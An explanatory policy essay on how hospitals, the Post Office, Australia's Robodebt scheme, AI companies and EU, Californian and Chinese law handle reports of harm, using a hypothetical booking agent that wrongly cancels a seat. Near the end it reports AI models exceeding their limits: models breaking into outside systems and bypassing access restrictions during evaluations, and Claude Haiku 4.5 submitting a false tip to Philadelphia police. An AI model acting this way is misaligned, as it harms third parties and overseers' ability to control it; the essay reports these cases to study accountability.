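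The company could also raise its correction rate by checking fewer reports and so confirming fewer failures. To guard against this, someone outside the booking team could check a random 50 of the 800 reports that nobody investigated. If three were genuine, the best estimate for all 800 would be 48, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 10 to 130.

### What people hear after a Martha's Rule call

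English hospitals do fairly well at acting on calls, since about three in five calls about acute deterioration led to a change in the patient's care. They seem to do worse at telling callers what they did. According to NHS England, the interim evaluation of Martha's Rule found that patients needed better communication about what staff had done after their calls. The national core standards now say that staff should tell callers the outcome, and the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes says its findings helped to shape those standards. The monthly figures record what happened to the patient but not whether anyone told the caller.

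Feedback also helps catch mistakes. If a reviewer attributes your father's confusion to a new painkiller and tells you so, you can point out that he was confused before he started taking it. If you hear nothing, you can't correct the error and you don't know whether to call again.

Slow follow-up is a problem elsewhere too. Déom and colleagues found that studies of longer-running schemes often described delayed or uncertain responses after a call. Reliable responses depended on protected staff time, dedicated teams and continued support from managers.

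Staff attitudes were mixed in the 20 studies that covered them. Some ward staff worried that the rapid response team would overturn their plans or that a call would undermine their judgement. In two studies, nurses feared professional repercussions if a patient in their care used the scheme. Some staff also described families' "concerns" as "complaints", which could delay help if staff replied by letter instead of examining the patient. But seven studies reported positive views, with staff describing the schemes as an extra layer of safety.

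In the interim evaluation, both staff and families felt that Martha's Rule promoted collaboration. A summary by the conference organiser Healthcare Conferences UK also mentions early signs that hierarchy was becoming less of a barrier to speaking up. These findings may not be typical. *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule* (Thana, Fylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design covering two wards and the outreach team at each of three sites. All three sites had volunteered and may have been unusually willing to be challenged.

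Staff can openly resist a reporting scheme. In *Why I have campaigned for Martha's Rule* (Mills), Martha's mother says that doctors at the Royal Berkshire pulled down posters for the earlier scheme there. She also describes a doctor who promotes Martha's Rule but admitted to bristling a little when someone used it for one of his patients.

### Why staff call the helpline themselves

Martha's case was mainly a failure of premise 5. Mills writes that her daughter's early warning score required immediate escalation the day before she collapsed, and that some of the ward's nurses thought she should be in intensive care. Mills had also told the hospital more than once that she was worried about sepsis. Three clinicians add in *Martha's Rule: a policy critique* (Sara, Walker and Welch, 2026) that the hospital already recognised parental concern as a reason for review. They conclude that a new route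 may not be enough when the underlying problem is how teams treat the routes they have.

A new route can still help by changing who receives the warning. Mills says she would have called if she had seen a poster. Her call would have reached people outside the liver team, which was resisting the move to intensive care. It could have saved Martha only if those people could have got her moved despite the liver consultants' objections.

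Staff made 1,937 Martha's Rule calls up to March 2026, even though they could call a rapid response team long before the rule existed. The rule gives them a route for when colleagues aren't responding. Martha's parents told NHS England that the calls are clear evidence of hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to challenge.

The published figures don't give the callers' reasons, so that reading is plausible but unconfirmed. Some staff may have been passing on a family's worry. Déom and colleagues also mention a study in which nurses used a family route as a workaround to get an urgent review, but the reason could have been a slow system as easily as an obstructive doctor. Staff have also kept calling since the launch. In NHS England's figures, they made 180 of 1,194 calls in the last three months of 2024 and 501 of 3,365 in the first three months of 2026, or about 15 percent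 both times.

If even half of the 1,153 staff calls about acute deterioration came from people whose colleagues had ignored them, then trained staff with access to the chart failed hundreds of times to get a response through the usual chain. A relative would presumably find it harder. Customer service workers are in a similar position to those staff when they believe you about the cancelled flight but don't have permission to restore a booking. An operator should therefore open its urgent line to its own staff as well as to outsiders.

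Institutions that ignore staff often ignore families too. Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care, published in June 2026, considered the experiences of 2,500 families. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's summary, the review found that staff had ignored women or dismissed their complaints, in a culture that silenced both parents and junior staff.

Training alone won't fix this. Under the core standards, as reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, staff should feel "empowered, supported and able to act" when someone raises a concern. The accompanying question for hospitals is whether staff would feel confident that they understand the scheme and their role in it. A nurse could feel that confidence and still lose an argument with a consultant. A better measure would be how often a ward carries out the reviewer's advice after disagreeing with it.

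### Complaints that end with an apology

Most reports to hospitals are less urgent than these calls, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often the reports lead to lasting change. The NHS in England receives more than 200,000 formal complaints a year. Most people complain to prevent harm to others, but many end up dissatisfied, according to *Do national policies for complaint handling in English hospitals support quality improvement*.

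This is partly because hospitals designed their complaints systems mainly to answer individual complainants, not to monitor or improve care, as *Learning from complaints in healthcare* explains. *Defining an integrative multidimensional framework for patient complaint management systems* similarly describes complaints as administrative tasks to be closed. A department that has to answer each complaint by a deadline has little reason to check earlier ones for the same problem.

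Closing a case quickly is often right for the person who complained. *Key strategies to improve systems for managing patient complaints within health facilities* cites British studies in which an apology, an explanation, or a single call or letter could settle more than half of complaints. But the review also reports Dutch evidence that complainants care as much about improvements as about their own redress. It suggests that public hospitals in Vietnam resolve complaints quickly to protect their reputations, often without learning from them. The travel company could likewise apologise for your lost seat, refund you and close the file while its agent kept matching reservations by surname.

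Investigations that look for wider causes can disappoint people in the opposite way, by leaving their own questions unanswered. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* summarises interviews with 70 staff and 18 patients and relatives at six NHS organisations. Investigators concentrated on why an incident had happened and how to prevent another. Participants generally understood this aim, but some felt that the investigation hadn't adequately addressed their concerns. Whoever receives a report therefore has to answer the person's question as well as the general one, and has to help with the person's immediate problem as well as fix the system.

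Defensiveness makes reports harder to handle. Some of the health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Responses to Complaints* said their organisation was defensive or had a culture of blame, but views were mixed. Support for staff who handled complaints varied, and some places held weekly debriefs after upsetting conversations.

Staff who receive good information and want to act on it can still struggle to make care safer. The bedside interviews in which O'Hara and colleagues collected patients' concerns were part of a randomised trial. Wards in one group received their patients' feedback and made plans to act on it. Rebecca Lawton and colleagues reported in 2017 that this produced no significant improvement in the trial's main measures of safety, though the trial may have missed small benefits. Difficulties seen in earlier pilot work may partly explain the result. Ward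 teams found it hard to get the right people together, and some plans stalled because they depended on other departments.

### Twenty years of warnings about Horizon

The best-known failures of this kind in Britain and Australia are Horizon, an accounting system, and Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme based on matching government records. Neither involved AI agents, but in both cases people reported real failures for years to organisations that had the means to check. The cases are famous because the organisations responded so badly, so they show how institutions can mishandle reports but not how often they do.

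The Post Office began installing Horizon, software run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The software sometimes showed less money in a branch than its accounts required. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, reported unexplained shortfalls from early on. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, north Wales, began reporting them in 2000 and refused to pay unless he could check the data. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

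Subpostmasters reported shortfalls to a helpline and to the Post Office's managers, auditors and investigators. The Post Office held them responsible for the shortfalls and suspected theft or carelessness. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although some Fujitsu staff could. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

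In a dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, the outside IT expert Jason Coyne examined the branch's helpline calls and concluded in 2004 that most came from faults in the system. The Post Office settled that case and kept prosecuting others. In 2010 an internal Post Office report defended Horizon and argued against an independent review, partly because any sign of doubt would put prosecutions on hold and raise questions about past convictions.

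Pressure built only after subpostmasters found one another. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and Bates helped found a campaign group that year. Eventually, 555 people sued together. In December 2019, about 19 years after Bates first reported his shortfalls, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust" and that its errors could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in May 2024, a few months after a television drama brought the case to a mass audience.

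### Robodebt's wrong sums

Australia's benefits agency used Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they had reported. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office's records usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. When the agency had no better evidence, it spread the income evenly across the period.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging their income over the year's 26 fortnights treats them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were unemployed. The calculation therefore produces a debt, even though they truthfully reported no income for those fortnights. They could disprove the debt with payslips, but some of the letters concerned work from years before.

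Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging was not consistent with the law. After the agency automated the process in 2016, complaints surged, and by the end of that year they were national news. People complained to the agency, ministers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a tribunal that heard benefit appeals. Ministers had already counted on large savings and defended the scheme as a way to recover overpayments. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency, took her concerns to the head of the department in 2017, but the scheme continued.

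That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Each person who won was freed from their own debt, but the agency kept using the same calculation for everyone else. This is a clear example of an institution settling reports one at a time without learning from them, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

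Court cases brought by Victoria Legal Aid finally forced the government to respond. In November 2019 it stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

### Why the receivers did not act

For the Post Office and the Australian government, accepting that a report was right meant giving up money they had claimed and admitting they had wronged other people. The longer they refused, the more they stood to lose by changing course. The Post Office's 2010 report is unusual because it puts this reasoning in writing. The travel company's booking team would have a smaller version of the same conflict of interest, especially if it had promised its managers that the agent would save money.

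Both institutions also kept complainants from learning about each other's cases. A subpostmaster who believed that no one else had a shortfall would suspect their own arithmetic, and a Robodebt recipient couldn't look up Carney's rulings. A receiver can easily avoid this by telling each reporter how many similar reports it has had. Reporters can use that number to judge whether they have reason to keep asking, though it doesn't prove that any of them is right.

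People could not disprove a record using only that record. The shortfall shown by Horizon was the main evidence that money was missing, and Robodebt used an average in place of actual earnings. The booking agent's log would mislead an investigator in the same way. Checking a report therefore requires another source, such as the airline's messages, a bank statement or a conversation with the person who supposedly asked for the cancellation.

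Some staff did see the problem but had no power to stop it. Taylor could describe what was wrong with Robodebt, and Martha's nurses could say she needed intensive care, but others made the decisions. Even friendly, well-trained phone staff can do little for callers if nobody above them has to respond.

### Whether an independent reviewer would help

The obvious remedy is to give the report to someone who can see the records and doesn't answer to the team being accused. Coyne and Carney both reached the right answer years before the institutions did, and neither needed to have built the system. Coyne had the helpline records, and Carney needed only the person's file and the rules on benefits.

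The main objection to having outsiders handle reports is that they take longer to understand the system and delay repairs that insiders could make. Sara, Walker and Welch make a similar argument about hospitals. Many Martha's Rule calls concern poor communication, delayed tests or discharge, which senior ward staff may be better placed to sort out. Sending every call to critical care nurses takes time those nurses need for unstable patients, and may reduce the pressure to improve the wards.

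The Horizon case gives this objection some support. In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. A year later the firm reported defects that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office then used that conclusion to defend Horizon. In 2015 it ended Second Sight's contract while the firm was still working on the cases. The investigation had lasted almost three years and had not settled the matter.

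Lack of access held Second Sight back more than lack of expertise did. The firm complained that the Post Office had withheld documents, including prosecution files. The High Court got further because the claimants eventually obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. Access was also a problem in the Robodebt case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not settle whether the averaging was lawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled and impeded the investigation. A reviewer who sees only what the accused institution chooses to show can make things worse by appearing to clear it.

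An operator can answer much of the objection by keeping repairs separate from disputes. If the booking team agrees that it cancelled the wrong seat, it should restore the seat without waiting for a reviewer. The reviewer would take cases where the team disagrees with the passenger and a random sample of the cases the team has closed. Engineers could explain how the agent works, but the reviewer would decide whether the explanation fits the evidence. The reviewer would also need to see similar reports together, because someone who judges one file at a time could repeat the tribunal's experience with Robodebt.

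Independent review costs money, and a small operator would probably have to share a reviewer with others. It also requires that the operator cannot sack a reviewer for an unwelcome finding, as the Post Office could with Second Sight. Independence is most useful when the operator would lose a great deal by agreeing with the person who reported the failure, and adds little when the error is simple and the operator readily admits it.

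### How AI companies answer people who aren't customers

The evidence here is thin and consists mostly of individual cases. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. By late 2024 ChatGPT would stop responding when an answer included his name. That prevented the false statement, but it also blocked true statements about him and answers about anyone else called Brian Hood.

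In April 2024 the privacy group noyb published a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In terms of the four steps, OpenAI had acknowledged the report and given a reason, but the error remained. The reason may have been sound, since a language model has no single entry for a birthday to edit. noyb campaigns against companies like OpenAI and was presenting one side of a dispute.

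Both cases are about what a chatbot said. A booking that an agent wrongly cancelled should be easier to correct than a false association inside a model. In the better-documented contacts involving agents, companies have mostly contacted the people affected, rather than the reverse. Anthropic wrote to organisations its models had broken into, but those organisations hadn't reported anything, so this shows that the company is willing to notify people, not how it responds to reports.

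There seem to be no published figures on how many outsiders report harm from AI agents, how many of those reports companies check, or how many reporters learn the result. Researchers could start to find out by working with an operator to select errors it has already confirmed. Volunteers would report some of these errors as customers and others as outsiders, and the researchers would record how far each report got through the four steps.

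## What the law requires receivers of reports to do

Whether anyone must respond to your complaint about the cancelled flight depends on what the law gives you: permission to report, a right to an answer, or a right to a remedy. Permission to report lets you send a complaint, but the receiver doesn't have to do anything in response. A right to an answer requires the receiver to tell you what it found or decided. A right to a remedy requires somebody to put things right, for instance by restoring your seat or paying compensation, and lets you go to court if they refuse.

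The EU and California have both passed AI laws that mostly just give the public permission to report, while China requires companies to answer reports. In Europe, the older law on personal data does more for people who report than the AI Act does.

### Complaints, explanations and incident reports in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's "provider" and "deployer" correspond roughly to an agent's developer and its operator.

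Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it in each country. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that they don't need a personal stake. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't oblige it to investigate a complaint, reply by a certain date or tell the complainant the result, although national procedures could require more.

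Since July 2026, a national authority has been able to ask the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, to look into a system that the Office supervises. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Office to reply within four months and to give reasons if it won't act. The Office can also act on a complaint from you, but it has no deadline for telling you whether it will.

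Article 86 comes closer to giving people a right to an answer. If an operator uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on you, and you think it has harmed your health, safety or fundamental rights, you can ask for an explanation. The operator must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could show a rejected job applicant a factual error but not unequal treatment of a group, and the operator would not have to reconsider the decision.

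Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| Provision | What it requires | Deadline | Systems covered |
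|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | The authority takes a complaint into account | None | Any covered by the rule in question |
| Article 86 | The operator explains its decision | None stated | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Article 73 | The developer reports a serious incident to the authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure | All high-risk systems, with narrower duties for some |

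These deadlines are outer limits. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. The 15 days run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a report from an affected person could start that period. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Up to 22 days could therefore pass between the developer learning of an incident and the authority acting. These measures, such as withdrawing a product from the market, protect other people but do not compensate the person who reported.

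Enforcement is also uneven. A company that breaks certain rules in the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those rules don't include Articles 73 and 86, so each country sets its own penalty for hiding an incident or refusing an explanation. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking any part of the Act that applies to the systems the Office supervises. Its fines go into the EU budget, but anyone setting a fine must consider what the company did to reduce the harm, which gives the company some reason to help you.

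### When the duties start

The July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Articles 73, 85 and 86 apply from that date, so you can already complain under Article 85 about a breach of any rule in force.

The August date probably has little effect so far on explanations and incident reports. The rules that define high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. If a high-risk system was on the market before those rules start, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to the companies behind it only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Any hiring agent in use today will have been on the market before December 2027, so neither Article 73 nor Article 86 seems to bind the companies behind it yet.

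An applicant might still have no right to an explanation in 2029 if the agent's design never changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Companies tend to update agents often, so agents may come under the rules sooner than a medical device that stays the same for years, but somebody will have to decide which updates count as significant.

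People can use their right to complain only if they can find the authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional, and lists none for France or Germany. Complainants in the other 19 countries can't learn from the list where to write, though those countries may still have an authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* named the same eight countries in the summer of 2026, and noted that the Commission had not published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents. The Commission's draft guidance, issued in September 2025, described the duty to report as partly an early warning system for harmful patterns.

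### Whether an agent counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act doesn't define AI agents, but the European Commission considers its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent runs on another company's model, the model's developer has duties for the model, and the agent's developer and operator have duties for the agent.

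How heavy those duties are depends on what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that change orders or issue refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which mainly require companies to tell people they are dealing with AI. Such an agent becomes high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions. A recruitment agent that screens CVs is also high-risk.

It's harder to tell whether general-purpose agents are high-risk because their developers don't choose every task. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* interprets the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines to mean that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its instructions and marketing don't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself change a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems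 Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A developer could therefore forbid customers to screen job applicants with its agent and stay outside the high-risk rules. A customer who used the agent for screening anyway could take on the developer's duties instead. The draft guidelines also treat several agents that contribute to one decision as a single system, so an employer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision between them.

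The AI Office generally supervises an agent when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most others. Tracing an agent's operator is already difficult, and people who don't know which model the agent uses may also not know which authority to complain to.

The Act largely exempts a person who runs an agent privately at home, because it places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, might have relied on this exemption.

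Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to officials at the AI Office. This duty applies whether or not the agent is high-risk, but it covers only serious incidents.

### What the passenger gets in Europe

The AI Act is little help to you in the booking case. The agent isn't high-risk, so you have no right to an explanation and its developer has no duty to report an incident. You may complain only if you have grounds to think somebody broke the Act, and cancelling the wrong person's flight probably doesn't break it. You could complain if the company failed to tell the stranger that she was dealing with AI, because you don't need a personal stake, but that wouldn't get your seat back.

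This gap is deliberate. According to the Act's Recital 170, European and national law already provide effective remedies, and the Act adds a right to complain. For example, you may be able to claim a refund under your contract with the airline.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies to customer-service agents because they handle personal data. You can ask the travel company for a copy of the data it holds about you and for corrections to anything false. It normally has to respond within a month, which is too slow if you're already at the check-in desk. If it misses that deadline, you can complain to the data protection authority, which has to tell you about progress or the outcome within three months. You can also sue for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR.

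### California's portal for the public

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concerns frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to create a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES now has a portal that takes confidential reports from both groups, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

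The definition is so narrow that few affected people will ever have something to report. It covers four kinds of event, of which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the first three:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
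- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous conduct. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm (Mayer Brown, 2025). Since an agent is a model combined with other software, a developer might rely on this exclusion even when the harm is this large.

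Losing your seat falls far below these thresholds. Even the Claude model that gained access to an outside organisation's database probably didn't cause a critical safety incident, since Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the Office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public have no deadline, but a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and an injured bystander would rarely know either.

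Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It doesn't have to reply to anyone. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, so someone who reported a failure couldn't use a request to check whether others had reported the same thing.

There is no public count of the reports received. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must publish anonymised, combined information each year, but only about incidents it has reviewed, so the summary can omit any reports from the public that it hasn't read.

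### China's duty to answer

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Article 15 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to provide a convenient way to complain, and to publish their procedure and their time limit for replying. They must deal promptly with complaints from the public, including people who aren't customers, and report back on the result.

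These rules give people a right to an answer from the company, which is best placed to look up what its agent did. But each company sets its own time limit and judges its own conduct. The rules also require companies to keep out content that the state forbids, so the complaints route also serves censorship. They cover services that generate content such as text or images for people in mainland China, so a booking agent that chats with customers would probably be covered, but one that only exchanges data with airlines might not be.

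The nearest duty in the AI Act is part of a new ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A developer whose system could foreseeably be used this way must have reasonable safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The people in such images are often affected people in the strictest sense, because they never used the system. Their reports can oblige the developer to act, but the ban doesn't require it to tell them what it did.

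Here is what the cancelled booking would get you under each law, assuming that it applied where you were:

| Law | Can you report it? | Does anyone have to answer? | Does it provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if you suspect a breach of the Act | No | No |
| GDPR | Yes, if it concerns your personal data | Yes, normally within a month | Sometimes, including compensation |
| SB 53 | The portal is open, but the event doesn't qualify | No | No |
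| China's Interim Measures | Yes, if the agent is a public generative AI service | Yes, within the company's own time limit | The company must handle the complaint, but no particular remedy is guaranteed |

None of these laws gives you an urgent line of the kind that some rules require for driverless cars.

### Choices in designing a reporting law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the choices in designing any system for reporting harmful events: which events count, what information a report contains, who must report and who may, and who receives the reports. Legislators made these choices for serious accidents in SB 53 and Article 73, and would make different ones in a law designed for a failure like the cancelled booking.

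| Choice | Article 73 | SB 53 | A law for the cancelled booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | Unwanted actions that are costly or hard to reverse |
| Information | The incident and its link to the system | Date, description, reasons it qualifies, internal use | Time, booking reference, what happened |
| Who must report | The system's developer | The model's developer | The operator, once it confirms a failure |
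| Who may report | Others can complain under Article 85 | Anyone | Anyone affected |
| Who receives | The national authority or AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | The operator, then an aviation regulator |

The California report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in, because broad criteria in past systems risked burying useful reports among irrelevant ones. A narrow definition is sensible for developers, who need to know exactly what they have to report, but it works less well for the public. If a form accepts only reports of disasters, officials can't learn from it about a common failure that nobody foresaw, and the report also recommends that agencies review submissions for new kinds of risk. A law could keep developers' duty to report narrow while letting the public describe any significant harm, and have trained staff decide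 which category it belongs in.

The choice of receiver matters because a general AI office may know little about flights. The report recommends sharing reports with agencies that have expertise and legal powers in the field concerned. An aviation regulator could recognise a dangerous or unlawful booking practice without new powers over AI. Confidentiality can encourage people to report, as in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation authority. An agency could still publish totals, such as how many unwanted cancellations each agent had caused, without naming passengers.

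### Whether to make a public channel compulsory

A stronger law would require operators to accept and answer reports from anyone, and require a regulator to examine those the operators failed to resolve. The best argument for it is that companies can report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit. The travel company's log records your cancellation as a success, so a company required to report failures would have nothing to report until you complained. Companies may also be unwilling to report failures they know about. The California report cites low compliance with compulsory reporting of harmful reactions to vaccines, and suggests that reporting works better when the reporter and the regulator want the same thing. A company that fears a fine or a recall does not want what the regulator wants, while the person it has harmed has little reason to keep quiet.

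Opponents worry that regulators would spend their time on misspelled names and late refunds while a report of a dangerous failure waited. Handling reports is also expensive. The California report cites an estimate that compulsory incident reporting would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although it expects the benefits to be far larger. Fake reports written with AI, like those sent to curl, would add to the work.

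How serious this problem is depends on what the law requires the regulator to do with each report. As an invented example, suppose the regulator receives 100,000 reports a year and each member of staff works 1,600 hours. Sorting every report for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, or ten or eleven people. Investigating every report for four hours would take 400,000 hours, or 250 people. Sorting them all and investigating only the most serious 5 percent would take about 23 people. A regulator may therefore be able to hire enough staff to read and sort every report, but not enough to investigate every one.

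The operator can also handle most complaints. A law on agents could require each complaint to go to the operator first, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does with complaints about banks. The regulator would receive the disputed cases, reports of serious danger and a count of everything else. It would still need to check a random sample of closed complaints and take reports directly from people who can't identify the operator.

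## How quickly a report can stop an agent

Premise 6 is that somebody acts on a report soon enough to reduce harm. A report is in time if somebody acts on it while they can still prevent a worthwhile part of the harm, which matters more than how many hours have passed.

By this standard, how quickly a response must come depends on when the agent's error would cause harm. If the travel company restores your booking 40 minutes after you call, but the gate closed after 30, you still miss the flight. If a clinic's agent adds a false allergy to your medical record, a correction three weeks later is in time as long as no doctor has relied on the record.

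### Which harms leave time to act

Some harms are done as soon as the agent acts, so reporting them mostly protects the next person. If an agent emails your test results to your employer, nobody can make the employer forget them. If a delivery robot knocks you down, you are hurt before you can report it.

Other harms accumulate, so a late report can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels ten bookings a day, each costing $300, and the company would have found the fault by itself after 30 days. A report that stops the agent on day 2 prevents 28 days of harm, or $84,000. One that stops it on day 20 still prevents $30,000. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update four days after starting its release, which protected many users even though it was too late for some.

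Some harms can also be undone, though often only until a deadline. The airline can give your seat back until it sells the seat or closes the gate. A mistake may also be only partly reversible. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring an earlier version of code doesn't call back a message the agent has already sent.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a failure and a response has five parts.

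| Part of the delay | When it ends | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody suspects a failure | Monitoring, notices, routine questions |
| Finding a recipient | They know whom to tell | An identifier on the agent or notice, or a shared phone line |
| Getting through | Someone able to judge the report has it | Enough staff, and few questions before a person answers |
| Judging | That person decides what to do | Access to records, and a rule agreed in advance |
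| Acting | The agent stops, or someone reverses its action | Authority to intervene, and a tested way to do it |

A reporting channel mainly shortens the second and third parts. It can also speed up judging and acting if the person who answers has the records and the authority to use them. It can't shorten the time people take to notice a failure, because they report it only after noticing it.

Suppose the agent cancels your seat on Wednesday evening and you find out at check-in 48 hours later, 45 minutes before the gate closes. You spend 15 minutes looking for a number and 35 on hold. The company then takes 10 minutes to check your story and 5 to restore the seat, for a total of 65 minutes, so you miss the flight. If the desk displayed the number of an urgent line, finding it and getting through might take 5 minutes, and you would have your seat back in 20 minutes.

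The line would have cut the total delay by only about 1.5 percent, from just over 49 hours to just over 48, but that would have been enough for you to catch the plane. A notice on Wednesday would have helped more, because with two days left you could have waited on hold and still flown.

In the cases involving AI developers, noticing the failure has often been the slowest step. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into outside systems, but it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began reviewing the transcripts. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its own systems, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

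### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

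The false tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police said they had not known about it until then and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. A phone line to Anthropic would not have shortened the first 72 days, because the police didn't know the tip existed. Even if a detective had read it, it would have looked like an ordinary message from a witness, since only Anthropic had the records that showed otherwise.

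The last nine days were easier to avoid. Anthropic may have needed some of them to confirm what had happened and look for similar cases, but it could have sent the police a two-line warning first and a full account later. Knowing the time of the tip and the page it came from would have let the police discard the tip straight away. Developers should send this kind of early warning whenever the recipient can use it before the investigation is finished.

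Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, including models that got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but partly because the tip ended up in a spam folder, for reasons the police didn't explain. If it had reached a detective, the harm could have grown for weeks as investigators followed a false lead or questioned an innocent person. The police were therefore right to object to the delay, even though it seems to have done them little harm.

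Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects other websites from similar tests, but it came too late to affect the July tip.

### Emergency access to driverless cars

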